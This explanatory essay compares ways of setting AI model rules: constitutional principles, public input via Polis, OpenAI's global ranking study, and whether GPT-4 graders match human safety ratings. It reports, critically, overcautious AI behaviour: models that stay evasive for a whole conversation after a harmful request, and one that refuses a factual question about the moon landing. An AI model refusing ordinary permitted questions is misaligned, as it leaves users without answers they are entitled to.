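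The company's raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the model would sometimes stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The new method was meant to correct this by making the model explain its objections instead. Raters preferred the resulting model to models trained on human harm ratings. But the researchers had told these raters to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favours a model trained not to be evasive.

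Bai, Kadavath and colleagues used about ten principles, which they admit they chose in a "fairly ad hoc" way, and they recommend that a larger set of stakeholders redevelop them. Mu and colleagues point out that a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" also leaves most of the judgement to the grader. The grader's pretraining text may therefore determine what the principle means. More specific principles give finer control, according to earlier work summarised in *C3AI* (2025), but then somebody has to think of each case. The provocative requests still came from hired workers, so a subject that none of them raised would be missing here too.

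The plainest objection to both methods is that they replace a few dozen raters with a handful of employees. If 40 contractors are too few to speak for everyone affected by a model, a research team is hardly better. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes the best case for the other side, arguing that the public can read and debate a list of principles but can't do much with thousands of opaque choices by raters. A tenants' group could notice that a constitution doesn't mention housing and complain, but it couldn't find the same omission in 40,000 comparisons. Still, being able to read the principles doesn't give the public a say in them.

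### A thousand Americans write the rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, sought public input. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The company's tools could not balance the sample by race. The researchers also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because they had run into problems with the data in a pilot without this filter.

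Participants voted on short statements on a website called Polis and could add their own after voting on at least 30. They submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing or merging duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that a constitution could not meet, such as having the AI report crimes. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or roughly 139 per statement, whereas most comparisons receive only one rating.

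The researchers did not simply count votes. Polis sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice the size of the other, and gave each statement a score:

consensus score = (share of group 1 who agree) × (share of group 2 who agree)

If 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller group support a statement, it would win an ordinary vote with about 72%, but its consensus score is 0.29. The researchers set the cutoff at 0.723, equivalent to roughly 85% support in both groups. They chose it so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

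*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this process still amounts to majority rule. The consensus score addresses this for large groups that vote alike, but not for small ones. If wheelchair users made up 2% of each group and all of them opposed a statement, it could still score 0.96. The score also excludes statements the two groups dispute. This moves the loss of disagreement from the ratings to the drafting of the rules, and leaves the constitution without guidance on the questions where a developer most needs it.

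About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version emphasised objectivity and access for disabled people more, and more often described good behaviour than bad. The researchers reworded the statements as instructions to the grader, merged similar ones by hand, and gave every principle equal weight. They left the model to settle conflicts between principles.

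They then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same:

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo points) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (Elo points) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Elo points come from chess and measure how often raters prefer one model to another. A 22-point lead means raters prefer the leading model about 53% of the time. The last score is labelled harmlessness in the paper's text but harmfulness in its table, so even the direction of this small gap is uncertain.

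The clearest difference was in social bias. The public model was less biased in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility, but the result could be due to chance because there was only one model per constitution. The public model was also more likely to answer factual questions that some people find controversial. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

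The model with the public's rules matched the public's answers to opinion polls less closely, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. People may not want a chatbot's answers to reflect their own opinions, in which case a close match with opinion polls is a poor goal for training.

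In the trial, Anthropic was no longer the only one writing the rules, but other failures remained. Both models trained on the same provocative requests, which had no special connection to the public's new principles. A rule about accessibility has little effect if few of the requests involve disabled users. Participants never saw examples of a model's answers, so two people could agree that an AI should be honest but disagree about what it should tell a dying patient. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed each principle.

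### OpenAI asks people to rank answers

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank answers rather than suggest rules. Roughly a third of them were in the United States. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. Participants had to read English but could explain their rankings in their own language.

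The company had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

That 80% is a weaker endorsement than it looks. GPT-5 Thinking had learned from human preferences, so it may have read popular opinion into vague parts of the Spec. The figure is also an average across all participants. OpenAI focused on the preferences they shared and left their disagreements for later research.

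OpenAI turned the gaps into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording, and kept the wording that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked those changes against people's written reasons. The researcher noticed details that the automated method missed, such as how people wanted the model to handle indirect hints of suicide, but the manual method would be slow with many more participants.

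OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against risks that participants had not considered, such as mass political manipulation, and adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, the company updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the new wording reflected what they meant. Its report includes no test of a model trained on the revised rules, so their effect on the model's behaviour is unknown.

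OpenAI's trial reduced recruitment bias, since people in Kenya and Chile could object to answers that a Californian team had approved. But OpenAI still chose the requests, had models write the answers, and decided which objections to accept. Participants had less power than the Americans who wrote Anthropic's principles, though they judged specific answers, which are more concrete than principles.

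### AI graders compared with groups of raters

All these methods use a language model to interpret a rule, so it matters whether the model's judgments of harm resemble people's. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) had five language models rate the safety of the 350 DICES conversations. They compared each model's ratings with the share of human raters (112 in total, by their count) who had called each conversation unsafe.

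GPT-4 did best when it analysed the conversation before giving a rating. Its yes-or-no verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the human average, compared with 0.51 for the median rater, and it came closer to the average than about four in five individual raters did. But the average of three randomly chosen people reached 0.72, and the averages of two random halves of the raters correlated with each other at 0.95. Replacing one rater with GPT-4 may therefore give a developer a better estimate of public opinion, but replacing a panel of three will probably give a worse one.

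GPT-4 passed 27 conversations that most raters called unsafe. In 17 of these, the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on medical, legal, financial or personal matters. GPT-4 also flagged 21 conversations that most raters passed, 15 of which involved a biased remark or a neutral reply to a hateful one. Google's safety experts had disagreed with the same pool of raters in much the same way. Using an AI grader like this may therefore bring a specialist's view of harm into training even if no specialist took part.

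The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 agreed more closely with some of ten groups defined by race and gender. They found no significant differences, but the data was too limited to rule them out. For Latina women, for example, any correlation between 0.44 and 0.64 would have been consistent with chance. People within a group often differed as much as people across the whole pool did.

Movva and colleagues tested whether a developer with few Black raters could use an AI grader to predict how Black raters would see an answer. They asked GPT-4 which of two groups had found a conversation more unsafe, comparing White raters with Black, Asian and Latino raters in turn. In every case, the correlation between GPT-4's guesses and the real differences was near zero. Later models may do better, but a developer would need ratings from the underrepresented group to find out.

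This result differs from the 94% accuracy of OpenAI's grader partly because the graders were asked different kinds of questions. The presence of an apology in an answer is nearly a matter of fact, but people disagree about whether a conversation is unsafe. Splitting a policy into small statements makes the grader more reliable because the people who wrote the policy have already made the difficult judgement.

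### How OpenAI combines them now

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company wrote its current rules. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. This group is larger and more varied than the research team behind the early rating instructions, though everyone in it works for OpenAI. The company also takes suggestions from the public.

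OpenAI argues that smarter models will still need written rules. A model can work out the answer to a mathematical problem, but intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs between values are right. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing specific to debate and the model would make all the decisions.

The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants and deliberately leaves out how the company trains for it. Different behaviours need different training methods, and OpenAI concedes that training can teach habits that contradict the Spec and will never cover every situation. It has published a set of test scenarios to measure how well its models comply. Reporting on Project Lily showed that contractors still rate ordinary conversations. Written policy, AI graders and human ratings all play a part in training, but OpenAI has not published how much weight each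 has, and outsiders can't tell whether a particular refusal came from a written rule or from contractors' ratings.

### What larger and weighted panels would cost

Developers could also keep human ratings and collect more of them. The raters who compared Anthropic's two constitutional models earned at least $15.50 an hour, and the contractor whom Vermes interviewed earned $55. If a comparison takes three minutes, the wages for a dataset of 30,000 comparisons would be roughly as follows:

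| Raters per comparison | Total ratings | At $15.50 an hour | At $55 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30,000 | $23,000 | $83,000 |
| Five | 150,000 | $116,000 | $413,000 |
| 100 | 3,000,000 | $2.3 million | $8.3 million |
| 100 for the 600 most disputed, one for the rest | 89,400 | $69,000 | $246,000 |

These figures leave out recruitment, training, quality checks and agency fees, which could add a good deal. The last plan still costs less than giving every comparison five raters, and it adds raters where they are most likely to matter. The developer would first have to find the disputed comparisons, perhaps by collecting a few ratings of every comparison or using a distributional reward model.

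Weighting costs no extra wages, but it makes the results less precise. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a model's users but only 5 of 100 raters, and every rater does the same amount of work. To correct this, the developer would count each of those five as 4% of the total and each of the others as about 0.84%. By the formula for the effective number of raters, the weighted pool is then about as precise as 68 equally weighted raters. The estimate of the group's opinion still rests on five people, and if they are unusual for their group, weighting magnifies the error.

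Recruiting more people from the group is better and may not cost much. To find 20 people with a condition that affects 1% of the population, a developer would have to screen about 2,000 applicants. At one minute per applicant and $15.50 an hour, the screening would cost about $520. The law may be a bigger obstacle than cost, since OpenAI's researchers could not select contractors by demographic group in 2022. Survey companies can recruit participants to match a population, as one did for Anthropic, but only on the characteristics they record.
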